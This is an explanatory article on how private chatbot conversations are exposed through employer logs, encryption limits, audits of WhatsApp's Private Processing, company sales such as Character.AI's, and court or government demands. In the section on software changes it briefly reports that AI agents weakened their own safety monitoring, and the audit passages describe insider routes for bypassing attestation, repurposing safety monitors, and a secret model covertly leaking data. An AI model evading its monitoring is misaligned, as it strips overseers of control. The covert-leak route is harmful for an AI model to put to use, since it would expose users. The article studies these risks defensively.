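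Employers have legitimate reasons to look at the logs. A bank has to know whether a trader is giving clients' secrets to a chatbot, and many companies already monitor email for similar purposes. Anthropic has also made some of the records less revealing by leaving file names and document titles out of its general activity feed since September. Employers now need a separate permission to see them.

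The Compliance API does not return conversations from the Claude Platform, Anthropic's service for companies that build their own software on its models. A university that had built its own chatbot this way could keep its own logs. In either case, the university would set the rules on whether the dean may read the student's letter. If it set no such rules, moving the archive from the provider to the university could leave the student with less privacy than before.

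### Which customers are covered?

A student who uses a free chatbot at home gets neither system. OpenAI's is for eligible business customers, and the data settings for ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans are unchanged, according to The Next Web.

Anthropic plans to support EFS on Claude Enterprise, Claude Code and the Claude Platform, and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The list doesn't include the Team plan for smaller groups or the consumer plans, so even a person on the most expensive personal plan can't hold her own key.

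Part of the reason is that few people could run the storage, guard the key and review the alerts themselves. A person planning an attack could also ignore the alerts about it. Consumers could still benefit from some of the protections, such as a record of which employees had read their conversations, but Anthropic does not offer that record on consumer plans either.

### What happens when a customer turns off its key?

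A customer can cut off the provider's access to old logs by disabling its encryption key, without deleting the logs. According to Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys*, Anthropic can no longer decrypt data encrypted with a key within about an hour of the customer disabling it. If the customer deletes the key, Anthropic can't recover the data.

The key protects only what Anthropic stored after the key took effect. It doesn't cover content that the university has already exported to a security program, which stays there. A customer can't remove or replace a key after attaching it.

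Flagged material is the most important exception. In rare cases, such as an investigation into severely harmful content, Anthropic preserves a conversation by re-encrypting it outside the customer's key, so the customer can't block the investigation. The customer receives a notice, even if software made the decision. Anthropic also reserves the right to keep flagged conversations for up to two years under ZDR. That rule is in a section headed "Retention regardless of arrangement", so it appears to cover EFS too, although the September announcement did not mention it.

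This makes control over the detection rules more valuable. If someone added politics to the rules, a flag on the student's letter might also give the provider grounds to keep a copy that the university's key doesn't control.

Turning off the key would also stop the search for attacks spread over time for that customer, because software that can't decrypt last week's conversations can't compare them with today's. Checks on each new prompt don't need the archive and could continue. A provider that requires retained data for its strongest models would probably stop offering them to a customer that had locked the archive. The university can therefore refuse further searches, but it may lose the service its students depend on.

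### How encryption ages

Old logs can also become readable without anyone giving up a key, if researchers find a weakness in the encryption or build computers powerful enough to break it. A large enough quantum computer could break some of the encryption that protects internet traffic today. The US post-quantum standards are designed to resist such attacks, and many organisations are moving to them.

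Whether a break exposes stored conversations depends on which encryption it affects. Systems like these usually combine two types. One scrambles the text using a secret key. The other, public-key cryptography, lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open network, and this is the type the post-quantum standards replace. A break in public-key cryptography might expose recorded internet traffic but leave a well-encrypted disk safe, unless the disk's key was sent in that traffic.

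An attacker can copy encrypted data today and wait for a way to read it. If someone stole the university's encrypted archive this year and the encryption failed in 2031, the thief could read the student's letter then. Turning off the key in 2027 would not prevent this, because the thief would no longer need the key. Re-encrypting the university's archive with a stronger method would not protect the stolen copy.

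Deleting data avoids this problem. If the provider and the university had erased every copy of the letter before the theft, their archives would have held nothing to decrypt. Even ZDR leaves some risk, because an eavesdropper could have recorded the encrypted letter as it travelled from the student's laptop, but only by monitoring that connection when the letter was sent.

The longer an organisation keeps its logs, therefore, the more it can lose to a future weakness. A thief who copies an archive with a 30-day limit gets at most 30 days of conversations. If an employer keeps transcripts for six years, the thief could get about 73 times as many days of its staff's work.

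## What happens when the software or the owner changes?

A provider can leave its encryption intact and still undo a safeguard by changing the software around it. Whoever holds the signing key, the secret key that marks software as an authorised release, can approve a monitor with a new purpose, and whoever writes the student's app can remove its checks. Someone who controls the settings that a server loads at startup may not need to release new software. AI systems can hold this power too. OpenAI reported in October that agents running on its models had weakened its internal safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

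Providers can't freeze their software, because they have to fix security flaws, sometimes within hours. The defences are therefore meant to make every change visible and stop a provider from sending one person a special version.

WhatsApp's Private Processing uses several of these defences, which at first fell short. Six consultants from Trail of Bits tested the system in February 2025, assuming that the attacker might be a Meta engineer. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes each problem the consultants found and what Meta did about it.

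### Does the published code match the running program?

A compiler turns source code, which people can read, into a program that a computer can run. A TEE measures the finished program, so a researcher who has read the source code still needs evidence that the program came from that code.

A reproducible build provides evidence that a program was compiled from particular source code. Anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file, and therefore an identical hash. If the provider added a single hidden instruction, the hashes would differ. Most software doesn't build reproducibly, because compilers often insert details such as the time and the machine's name.

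WhatsApp's servers did not have reproducible builds. Meta's engineers manually compiled the firmware that checks the operating system before starting it, and they kept the result in internal storage. Hess and colleagues describe how an engineer could have exploited this by replacing the firmware, which should compare all 32 bytes of a hash, with a version that compares only the first four. Four bytes have about 4.3 billion possible values, so a computer could keep altering a malicious program until those four bytes of its hash matched. Matching all 32 bytes this way would take too long to be practical.

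The altered firmware would have behaved normally in tests and entered the public log as part of a legitimate release. Hess and colleagues thought one engineer could have hidden malicious code this way with little chance that anyone, including Meta's security staff, would ever find it.

Meta now builds these components automatically from recorded source code, or checks them against recorded hashes. That makes it much harder for one engineer to act alone. When the auditors checked the fixes, outsiders still couldn't rebuild the complete system, so the auditors rated the problem only partly resolved. Gloria Z mentions a common substitute, in which a separate service such as GitHub Actions compiles the program and certifies which source code it used. Users then have to trust that service.

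### How a transparency log works

A transparency log is a public record of software releases that allows additions but no deletions. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper that the company updated in October 2026, explains how WhatsApp uses one:

1. Meta archives the new software and sends its hash to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that keeps the log.
2. Cloudflare records the hash and the time, and signs a statement that it has done so.
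3. When a phone connects, the server presents this statement along with its attestation.
4. The WhatsApp app checks the signature, using a copy of Cloudflare's public key inside the app. If the statement is missing or out of date, the app sends nothing.
5. Meta gives the software to eligible researchers, who can look for anything suspicious.

The app's refusal in step 4 prevents Meta from running unrecorded software on users' messages, but Meta could still record malicious software and run it. Hess and colleagues call the standard they applied "eventual transparency", meaning that malicious code may run as long as somebody is likely to discover it eventually.

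The auditors found several ways around the original checks. The app verified that a statement came from one of Meta's logs at Cloudflare but didn't check which one, so an engineer could have registered spyware in a test log that nobody watched. Statements also never expired, so an engineer could have waited for researchers to find a flaw in an old version, then put that version back into service and used the flaw to extract messages. The server also checked its AI model and other files against the log, but if they didn't match, it printed an error and still started.

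Meta fixed all three. Apps now accept only approved logs, and statements for the main server software expire after three weeks. Meta also publishes a list of withdrawn software every three hours, so it can cut off a bad version sooner.

The log itself still has a weakness. Cloudflare signs each batch of entries separately, so Cloudflare and Meta together could show a researcher one version of an old batch and show phones another. People could catch this only by comparing every batch they had ever received. The auditors suggested linking the batches by hashing, as a TEE links its measurements, so that two people with the same latest value would know they had the same history. Meta replied in 2025 that cheating already required two separate companies to cooperate, and promised cryptographic verification in future versions. Its October 2026 white paper still describes the record as "a simple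 log maintained by a third party".

### Settings that the measurement misses

In the most instructive finding, the server loaded a file of settings after the hardware had measured its software. Linux, which these servers run, has a setting called LD_PRELOAD that loads an extra piece of code before a program starts. An engineer could have disguised spyware as one of the log statements that the server copies at startup, then used LD_PRELOAD to run it. The measured software would still have matched exactly what Meta had published, so phones would have accepted the attestation and sent their messages to the spyware.

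A similar gap involved the tables that tell an operating system what hardware it is running on. These tables can contain small programs, and the host machine supplied them to the TEE, which did not measure them. The auditors showed that they could use a fake table to write data of their choice into the protected memory.

Meta now includes a hash of the hardware tables in the measurement. It also restricts the settings file to a fixed list of settings, whose values can be up to 50 characters long and contain only letters, digits, dots, dashes and underscores. This blocks the attack because LD_PRELOAD isn't on the list and a file path needs slashes.

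Rules like these keep code out of settings, but they might not stop someone from repurposing a monitor. Suppose the student's provider let a setting determine what subject its monitor looks for. The word "politics" has eight letters and would pass the character check. A lower threshold for raising flags would be just a number, so the rules might not stop that change either. Trail of Bits advises developers to either measure all the data a TEE loads or treat it as potentially hostile. Of these two options, only measuring the setting would reveal that the monitor's subject had changed.

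### A log of instructions that nobody can read

A public hash also reveals little if the provider keeps the underlying file secret. Meta lets researchers examine the programs that run in Private Processing, but it does not share the AI models or their system prompts (the standing instructions for each model). The log contains only their hashes. Hess and colleagues say that contracted reviewers can see such files under confidentiality agreements.

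If the student's provider used the same arrangement, the monitor's instruction would probably count as a system prompt, so changing "bioweapon synthesis" to "political affiliation" would add an entry to the log. Outsiders would know that an instruction had changed and on what day, but correcting a spelling mistake would add the same kind of entry.

The hashes of these private files are also flawed, because they cover the files' contents in alphabetical order of file name, but not the names. An engineer could add a spare file to a folder before logging it, then rename the files without changing their order, so that the server reads the spare one as its instruction. The hash would stay the same. The audit report's opening summary lists this problem as resolved, but its detailed review lists it as unresolved. Meta responded that private files can't contain unmeasured code, and that code review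 and access controls limit the danger further. The restriction on code is a good defense against an attacker who wants to run spyware, but a weaker one against repurposing, because a monitor's instruction is only text.

A secret model could also leak information about the messages it processes. Hess and colleagues describe a model trained to pad its answers with invisible characters whenever a message contains certain keywords. Encryption hides the words of an answer but not its length, so someone watching the network could tell which requests contained the keywords. Meta did not fix this, saying that the attack would be sophisticated and would reveal very little about people the attacker couldn't identify.

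### Can a provider single out one user?

A provider that wanted one journalist's messages could log a malicious version of its software, run it on a single server and hope that nobody examined it before she connected. The provider would also have to recognise her requests and send them to that server.

WhatsApp makes this difficult by hiding users' network addresses behind a relay run by another company, Fastly. The phone also encrypts the request with a public key so that Fastly can't read it. In the system the auditors tested, an insider could have given the journalist's phone a public key that nobody else had, and then recognized her requests by which private key decrypted them.

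Phones now get their keys from Fastly, so Meta can't give one person a special key without Fastly's help. With this and the log in place, a dishonest Meta would have to put malicious software where it might receive anyone's messages, including those of a researcher looking for such software.

Meta's white paper lists separate logs for server programs, models, prompts and approved machines, but none for the WhatsApp app. An update to the app could remove every check described so far, and it would be up to researchers to notice the change.

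### Extra signatures and waiting periods

Requiring several people to approve a release prevents one person from misusing the signing key. Hess and colleagues recommended that two engineers from independent teams approve every entry in WhatsApp's log. One would take responsibility for the change, and the other would confirm that the automatic build had produced the logged hash. Meta's published response describes the automatic builds but doesn't mention the two approvals.

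For the safeguards to withstand a decision by management, each release would also need a signature from outside the company, and the app would have to reject updates without it. The outside signer would need enough time and expertise to understand each update, or its signature would offer little protection.

If an app accepted only software that had been in the log for 14 days, outside researchers would have time to raise the alarm before a new version read any messages. But an urgent security fix would also have to wait 14 days. A provider could partly address this by withdrawing faulty versions immediately while still making new ones wait, though it would have to suspend the service if it withdrew a version before the replacement was ready.

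Meta's published process has no such waiting period, and researchers may receive software after it has gone into use. Meta may withhold a release from researchers, typically for up to 90 days, if it fixes a flaw that isn't yet public. The statement for the main server software expires after about three weeks, so a malicious version could go out of use more than two months before researchers saw it. The auditors advised Meta to set a maximum delay and, where secrecy was unavoidable, to have an independent reviewer examine the changes and publish the result.

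| Defence | What it detects | What it prevents | Who could still defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducible build | A program that doesn't match its source code | Nothing by itself | Someone who hides malicious code in the source |
| Transparency log | A new version, and its purpose if outsiders can read it | Nothing by itself | The provider and the log keeper together |
| App that refuses unlogged software | A server running unrecorded software | Sending data to that server | Whoever writes the app |
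| Anonymous routing | Nothing by itself | Steering one person to a chosen server | The provider and the relay together |
| Several signatures | An improper request, if a signer reports it | Release by one person acting alone | Anyone with authority over all the signers |
| Waiting period | A harmful change before it takes effect, if someone looks | Immediate use of a new version | Whoever writes the app |

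### What does a buyer acquire?

A new owner can obtain most of this control without attacking anything. In a share sale, the buyer acquires the company itself, including its logs, signing keys, staff and contracts. The servers keep running the same software under the same keys, so no technical check detects the sale. In an asset sale, the buyer chooses what to take, which may be little more than the user data.

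The buyer can also propose new terms to users. Three older cases show how differently promises can fare.

When Facebook agreed to buy WhatsApp in February 2014, WhatsApp's co-founder Jan Koum told users that nothing would change for them. That April, the FTC warned both companies by letter that they had to keep WhatsApp's existing privacy promises, and that they needed users' clear consent before using data already collected in ways that broke those promises. In August 2016, WhatsApp announced that it would share users' phone numbers and information about their use of the app with Facebook, partly to improve advertising. Existing users had 30 days to opt out of the advertising use.

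After European regulators intervened, Facebook paused the sharing for advertising in Europe that November, and in 2018 WhatsApp signed an undertaking with the UK regulator not to share UK users' data until it could do so lawfully. The European Commission also fined Facebook €110 million for telling merger officials in 2014 that it couldn't reliably match accounts on the two services automatically. End-to-end encryption, which WhatsApp had finished introducing a few months before it changed the terms, held up better than Koum's promise and kept Facebook from gaining the text of people's messages.

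Toysmart, an online toy shop, had promised never to share customers' information with third parties. When it failed in 2000, it offered to sell its customer list, which included children's names and birthdays. The FTC sued, then agreed to a settlement that would have let Toysmart sell the list only with the rest of the business, to a buyer in a similar field that would keep the promise. Many states objected that this was too lenient. No suitable buyer appeared, and in 2001 a subsidiary of Disney, Toysmart's majority owner, paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed.

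The genetic testing company 23andMe had DNA data from about 15 million customers when it went bankrupt in March 2025. It had promised not to give their data to insurers or employers without consent, but its privacy policy allowed it to transfer the data in a bankruptcy. More than two dozen states sued to stop a sale without customers' consent, and the court appointed a privacy ombudsman to advise it. A non-profit led by the company's co-founder Anne Wojcicki eventually bought the company for $305 million and agreed to keep the existing privacy policy. By then, about 1.9 million customers had asked the company to delete their data, which protected them regardless of who bought it.

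### The sale of Character.AI's conversations

A similar dispute over AI conversations was under way in December 2026. Character.AI, where people talk to AI versions of fictional characters, therapists and others, filed for bankruptcy in October. *Private chats could be part of this AI company's bankruptcy sale* (Bradbury, 2026) reports that an early proposal covered chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, as well as location data and the company's internal risk scores.

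Character.AI chats include romantic role-play, medical histories and suicidal thoughts. Users who asked the chatbot about privacy could get a reassuring answer, such as this one quoted in a Justice Department filing: "I won't share anything from our conversation unless you give the okay." But the company's policy allowed it to transfer personal information if it sold the business, according to Smalley (2026), *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*.

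Congress added rules on selling personal data to US bankruptcy law in 2005, partly in response to the Toysmart case. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) explains that these rules apply only if the privacy policy in force on the day of the bankruptcy filing prohibits the transfer. If it does, a sale that breaks the policy requires an ombudsman's advice and the court's approval after a hearing. A company can therefore avoid this process if it promised its users very little or weakened its promise before filing.

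Character.AI argued that its policy permitted the sale. The Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the policy "ambiguous" and pointed out that the company had updated it on 1 July, while looking for a buyer, though a version from August 2025 already allowed the company to disclose information in a sale. At a hearing on 30 October, the judge did not order the appointment of an ombudsman but "strongly encouraged" the company to consider one.

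Attorneys general from 42 jurisdictions objected to the early proposal. On 2 December, Character.AI announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. The bidder was formed one day before Character.AI selected its first bid, of $10 million. If the court approves the sale, adults' chats will transfer with the platform, but the company says under-18s' accounts and data will not. Novara Media's *Chatbot Firm Linked to Teen Suicide Wants to Sell Private Chats* (2026) reports that Disney would separately pay $20 million for intellectual property. The Disney deal, as first proposed, excluded user data.

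The states' objections may have helped protect minors, but the exclusion depends on the company knowing which users are minors. A 15-year-old who claimed to be 20 could be treated as an adult.

Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Smalley that the buyer would have to follow the old privacy policy until users agreed to a new one. Some might agree in return for an incentive. She also warned that several months of chats can identify a person even without a name, and argued that users should have to opt in before a seller passes on their data. An opt-in rule would have made the archive much less valuable to a bidder, and that is probably the main way it would protect users.

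A buyer may want a company's records but not the business itself. Smalley reports that Google offered the defunct Spirit Airlines $10 million for employees' personal data to train AI models.

### The student's letter changes hands

Suppose the student's provider gets into financial trouble and a political advertising company buys it. Her letter about university funding is now useful to the new owner, and what the company can do with it depends on where it is stored.

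If the provider deleted the letter and its backups before the sale, the buyer cannot read it. Under a 30-day limit, a letter written six weeks before the sale would be gone, but one written the week before would still be in the logs. The new owner could switch off the deletion schedule on its first day. That might break the provider's promise and the law, but the letter would still exist during any legal dispute. The student would do best to delete her conversations as soon as she heard about the sale, although the provider might keep any that its monitor had flagged.

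If the university holds the encryption key in its own cloud account, the key doesn't transfer when the provider is sold, but permission to use it might. After a share sale, the provider's software would keep the same login and could keep using the university's key service to decrypt conversations. The university would have to withdraw that permission before the buyer copied the archive. In an asset sale, the buyer would more likely need a new login, which the university could refuse to approve.

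The university's contract might let it cancel and demand deletion of the data if the provider is sold, but the university would have to negotiate that clause before the sale. Even a clause that forbids the provider to transfer the contract to another company may fail in a US bankruptcy, because the court can often override it.

A monitor sealed in a TEE would keep checking only for bioweapons as long as its software stayed the same. But the buyer would own the signing key, so it could release a version that also flagged political letters, enter it in the log and send the student's next letter to it. Her app would accept the new version because the log entry was genuine. If the app enforced a waiting period, she would have that long to find out and leave. But the buyer could also publish a new app without the waiting period, so she would be protected only until she installed it or the provider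 stopped supporting the old one.

Letters that the old version had already encrypted would be harder for the buyer to read, because in the signed-plan design the decryption key works only for the exact software that created it. But the same rule would lock everyone out of the archive after every routine security fix, so a working service needs a way for an old version to pass its key to a new one. If the provider's signature is enough to approve the handover, the buyer can open the archive with its first update. The buyer would need the university's approval if the old version also required the university's signature.

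## Which safeguards withstand a government or court demand?

A government can get the student's letter without buying her provider, either by going to court or by using a law that lets it give the company orders directly. Authorities can demand that a company hand over stored data, keep data it would have deleted, surrender its encryption keys, change its software, or withdraw or redesign a product. Some safeguards leave the company unable to comply, while others only give it an argument to make in court.

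| Demand | What leaves the company unable to comply | What only gives it grounds to object |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over stored data | It no longer has the data, or only someone else can decrypt it | Privacy policies, contracts and limits on purpose |
| Keep data due for deletion | The text never becomes readable on its servers | Deletion schedules and promises of zero data retention (ZDR) |
| Surrender keys | Only the customer, the user's device or a sealed chip holds them | Harm to other users who share the same keys |
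| Change the software | Each new version needs approval from someone outside the company, who refuses | The cost of the work and the limits of the law |
| Withdraw or redesign a product | Nothing | Privacy rights and limits on the government's powers |

### Handing over what the company has stored

US police usually need a search warrant to get the text of someone's conversations. A subpoena or a lesser court order can be enough to get a name, an email address or similar account details. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for content in the first half of 2026, 620 for other account data and 28 in emergencies, up from 75, 224 and 10 in the previous six months.

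In that earlier period, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests, but only one of the ten emergency requests. Anthropic received two content requests in the second half of 2025 and provided data for both. It says it rejects requests that are too broad or vague, and tells users about requests unless the law forbids it or there is an emergency. Companies turn away some demands, but police who ask for a stored conversation usually get it. Anthropic reports US national security demands separately, after a one-year delay and only in ranges such as 0–99.

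Civil lawsuits can reach far more text, because each side can demand relevant evidence from the other. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reported that, in *The New York Times*' copyright suit, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers 20 million ChatGPT logs with users' identifying details removed. The newspapers wanted to see how people used ChatGPT to produce text that allegedly infringed their copyright, and neither they nor the court had to suspect any of those users of wrongdoing.

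OpenAI had offered to search the logs itself and produce only the conversations that involved the newspapers' work. Wang rejected this, and a district judge upheld her decision, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI also raised privacy concerns, but Law360 reports that Wang found it had not shown why removing identifying details, together with existing court orders, would not protect its users. In March 2026 she ordered the company to produce another 88 million logs of ChatGPT's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*.

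Removing names might not hide the student's identity. Her letter mentions her course, her university and her member of parliament, so a classmate could recognise it.

A ruling on 3 December 2026 could weaken users' position further. Survivors of the Tumbler Ridge shooting, victims' families and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI. The court in California already had the attacker's ChatGPT logs, and OpenAI wanted them kept from the public. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that the logs be made public on 8 December, except for conversations about making weapons and explosives.

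One of OpenAI's arguments relied on the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law that restricts when online services may disclose people's messages. Corley found only that OpenAI had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT, so another company might succeed with a better argument. The act is one of the main reasons police get a warrant before reading stored email, and it generally stops email providers from giving the text of messages to people who are suing someone. If other courts decide that the act does not cover chatbots, their users would depend more on the Constitution and on companies' own policies.

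If the provider deletes the letter before the demand arrives, it can't hand the letter over under any of these requests. But it may still have the monitor's output, such as Anthropic's classifier scores or OpenAI's safety signals. If someone had changed the monitor to flag political content, a court could obtain the label "political" long after the letter was deleted.

### Keeping what the company would have deleted

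Six months before the order for 20 million logs, Wang had required OpenAI to keep them. OpenAI's objection in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025) quotes her order of 13 May 2025 to "preserve and segregate all output log data". OpenAI called the order sweeping and unprecedented and said it threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of people, but the company had to obey it during the appeal.

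The order applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and to most business developers. According to OpenAI, it didn't apply to ChatGPT Enterprise, to the Edu plan for universities, or to developers with zero data retention (ZDR).

The judge clarified that her preservation order excluded Enterprise customers, but OpenAI had their conversations on its servers, and another judge might decide differently. Zero data retention (ZDR) customers had stronger protection because OpenAI had kept none of their prompts or answers to preserve.

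OpenAI's general duty to preserve chats ended on 26 September 2025 under an agreement between the parties. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and to continue saving the output of certain accounts. In October 2025, OpenAI said that only a small, audited legal and security team could access the preserved data. OpenAI's legal team might therefore still have had access to a conversation that an American user deleted in June 2025.

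A US law enforcement agency can require a provider to preserve an account's data for 90 days while the agency seeks a warrant, without first asking a judge. Anthropic received seven such requests, covering 29 accounts, in the second half of 2025. If the student wrote her letter on 1 March and the provider planned to delete it after 30 days, a request on 20 March would keep it until 18 June, and the agency could then renew the request.

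Zero data retention (ZDR) doesn't rule out an order to start recording new prompts, and the contract would only give the provider a reason to object. If the student's laptop encrypted her prompts so that only a trusted execution environment (TEE) could decrypt them, the provider would have no readable text to record without changing the software.

### Surrendering the keys

Lavabit was a small American email service that attracted customers by encrypting their stored mail. In June 2013 the FBI got a court order to record whom one customer was writing to and when, but not the contents of the messages. The customer was almost certainly Edward Snowden, who had just leaked secret documents about US surveillance.

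That fairly narrow demand came to threaten everyone who used the service. As the Fourth Circuit's *In re: Under Seal* (2014) explains, Lavabit protected the traffic of more than 400,000 users with five pairs of keys. When its owner, Ladar Levison, let the FBI attach a recording device, it captured mostly scrambled text. The court then ordered him to hand over the keys, even though they would also let the FBI read other customers' traffic.

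Levison had offered to collect the information himself for $2,000. The government refused because it wanted the results in real time and would have had no way to verify them. After losing in court, he gave the FBI the keys as 11 pages of largely illegible characters in 4-point type. The judge fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied a usable copy. He did so two days later and shut the service down.

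The government had relied on a law about recording devices and a warrant under the Stored Communications Act. The appeal court upheld the penalty in 2014. According to Just Security, the court did not decide whether the law on recording devices can compel a company to give up its keys, because Levison had not properly raised the point in the lower court. An AI company could therefore still argue that the law can't compel it to do so.

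Temporary keys like those of Off-the-Record Messaging could have limited the damage by keeping old traffic unreadable, although the FBI could still have impersonated the server afterwards. For stored conversations, if the key exists only in the customer's account or inside a trusted execution environment, the provider has no key to hand over.

Even if the provider can't copy a key, its detection software may still be able to use it. A court might order the provider to use that access to decrypt one student's conversations and hand them over. The university could prevent this by disabling the key, but only if it learned of the order in time.

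The authorities could also go straight to the university, as Anthropic encourages them to do. The university may defend its students' privacy more vigorously than a distant company would, or it may have no lawyer available and hand over everything within a day.

### Changing the software

A court can sometimes get around encryption by making a company alter its encryption program. Hushmail, a Canadian email service, told customers that not even its employees could read their encrypted mail. *Encrypted E-Mail Company Hushmail Spills to Feds* (Singel, 2007) reported that the company had given US investigators 12 CDs of email from three accounts. The investigators were pursuing steroid dealers and had used a treaty to get a Canadian court order. According to *Private Email Not Always Hush Hush* (Geist, 2007), the emails became the basis of the case against a 23-year-old Californian.

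Hushmail offered two versions of its service. In the simpler one, the customer's passphrase briefly passed through Hushmail's server, which could save it. In the other, a small program in the customer's browser did the encryption, so the passphrase never left the computer. But that program also came from Hushmail's server, so the company could send a particular user an altered version that reported the passphrase back. Singel (2007), in *Hushmail To Warn Users of Law Enforcement Backdoor*, reported that the company acknowledged a court could make it treat a named user differently. A chatbot that encrypts prompts in a web page would have the same weakness.

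Apple's dispute with the FBI tested how far such an order can go. The FBI wanted to unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the 2015 San Bernardino shooting, but the phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a magistrate judge on 16 February 2016 ordered Apple to help under the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their other decisions.

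The FBI would have received software that turned off the iPhone's automatic erasing, let a computer enter the guesses and added no delay between them. Apple's hardware needs about 80 milliseconds to check each guess, so a computer could have tried all 10,000 four-digit passcodes in about 13 minutes. The FBI needed Apple because an iPhone runs only system software that Apple has signed. In its *Apple iPhone Access MOTION to COMPEL* (2016), the government argued that Apple should have to comply because it "retains the technical ability to comply".

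Two weeks later, a magistrate judge in New York refused a similar request, finding that the act did not authorise it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc. to Assist*. No higher court settled the disagreement. The FBI dropped its San Bernardino request after paying an outside party to get into the phone, and someone supplied the passcode in the New York case.

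Under the All Writs Act, courts consider how much an order would burden the company. Apple could argue that its engineers would have to write and test a dangerous new version of its operating system. An AI provider whose monitor follows a written instruction would have a weaker argument, because adding "or criticises the government" to the instruction takes a few seconds. Being able to change the instruction easily helps a safety team respond to new attacks, but it would also make it easier for a government to persuade a judge that its request is modest.

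A public update log would make such an order harder to carry out in secret. If the customer also has to approve any software that decrypts stored data, the provider can't comply alone, and the court would need to order the customer to approve the software too.

### Withdrawing or redesigning a product

Apple's optional Advanced Data Protection feature keeps the keys to iCloud backups, photos and notes on users' own devices, so Apple can't decrypt that data even under a valid warrant. Without the feature, Apple holds the keys and can hand over readable copies. After Apple introduced the feature, the British government demanded that Apple change it.

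In January 2025 the UK government gave Apple a technical capability notice, a secret order to maintain the ability to help with investigations. The claimants' lawyers at Leigh Day say the notice apparently relied on section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor* reports, citing court documents, that the notice required Apple to remove encryption where "reasonably practicable" and to provide access under a warrant. The notice covered users worldwide.

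Apple stopped offering the feature to new British users that February. It could not turn the feature off for existing users, because the keys were on their devices. Apple said it would instead give them time to disable it themselves if they wanted to keep their iCloud accounts. It had not set a deadline by 19 November 2026, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). The encryption therefore kept protecting existing users, but it did not prevent Apple from having to withdraw the feature for new ones.

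American politicians objected that the notice might expose US citizens' data, and in autumn 2025 the UK government reportedly replaced it with one that covered only British users. A tribunal dismissed Apple's original challenge because circumstances had changed. Apple and several campaigners have now brought a new challenge. Apple argues that the act does not give the government power over the security services a company offers, and that the notice interferes too much with people's rights.

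On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the notice exists, which the government had refused to do for almost two years. The notice's contents remain secret, and the judges haven't decided whether it is lawful. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, reports that the hearing on that question will take place in the first half of 2027. If the government wins, it might use the same power against a British chatbot service that encrypted prompts on users' devices.

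A government order can also take an AI model off the market. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using them, citing an alleged way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic suspended the models for everyone, saying this was the only way to comply, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use* (2026).

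DW reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to report any malicious activity to the US government. The department could impose them again if circumstances changed. Such an agreement could help the government catch dangerous attacks early, but its effect depends on what counts as "malicious". If a future government defined the word to include organising a protest, Anthropic would have to either comply or object and risk losing its best product. Encryption would not help much, because the government's leverage would be its control over whether Anthropic could sell the product at all.

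### When the law makes companies report

US law requires an online service that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, even without a police request. OpenAI sent 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, about 160 for every government request it received for user data, although several reports may concern the same person. According to OpenAI, a report may include information about the user along with the illegal material, and the centre passes it on to the police after a review.

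This duty is why OpenAI exempts flagged images from ZDR. Since 2024, companies have also had to preserve the contents of a report for a year. A customer's contract can't override either duty.

However, the law does not make companies search for the material, partly because of the US Constitution. If Congress required the searches, courts might treat the companies as agents of the police, who generally need a warrant, and throw out the evidence. Most large companies choose to search anyway, for good reasons, and how they search determines how wide the exception becomes.

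Anthropic made 12,614 reports in the first half of 2026 by comparing hashes with those of known material, and 2,018 using a classifier for new material. A match with a known image is unlikely to be a mistake, but a classifier might flag a photo of a toddler's rash that a parent uploaded for medical advice. An employee might then have to look at it.

Some newer laws require companies to watch for particular subjects in conversations with chatbots. A California law in force since January 2026 covers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. Their operators must have a procedure for responding when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, so they need some way to detect those thoughts. From July 2027, they must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, without including personal information. New York has a similar rule on detecting suicidal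 thoughts. The CHAT Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would go further and require companies to tell a parent when a child's conversation involves suicide.

These rules address real dangers, and the California report contains only totals. But they also establish that a legislature can choose a subject and require companies to look for it. A later law could require the same monitoring for a different subject and require companies to report names. Critics of Apple's photo-scanning plan had a similar concern: they feared that governments would add to the list of images it searched for.

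### The case for lawful access

Governments argue that nobody should be able to put evidence permanently beyond a judge's reach. A British government spokesperson quoted by Martin said that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home, parcel or car, and that the online world should be no different. The spokesperson added that elected governments and independent judges, not technology companies, should make decisions about public safety.

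Privacy campaigners sometimes give this argument too little weight. The Florida man who told ChatGPT about his plan to kill his former girlfriend left evidence that may have saved her life. A judge also has to follow published law and hear appeals, while a company can change its encryption policy without asking anyone.

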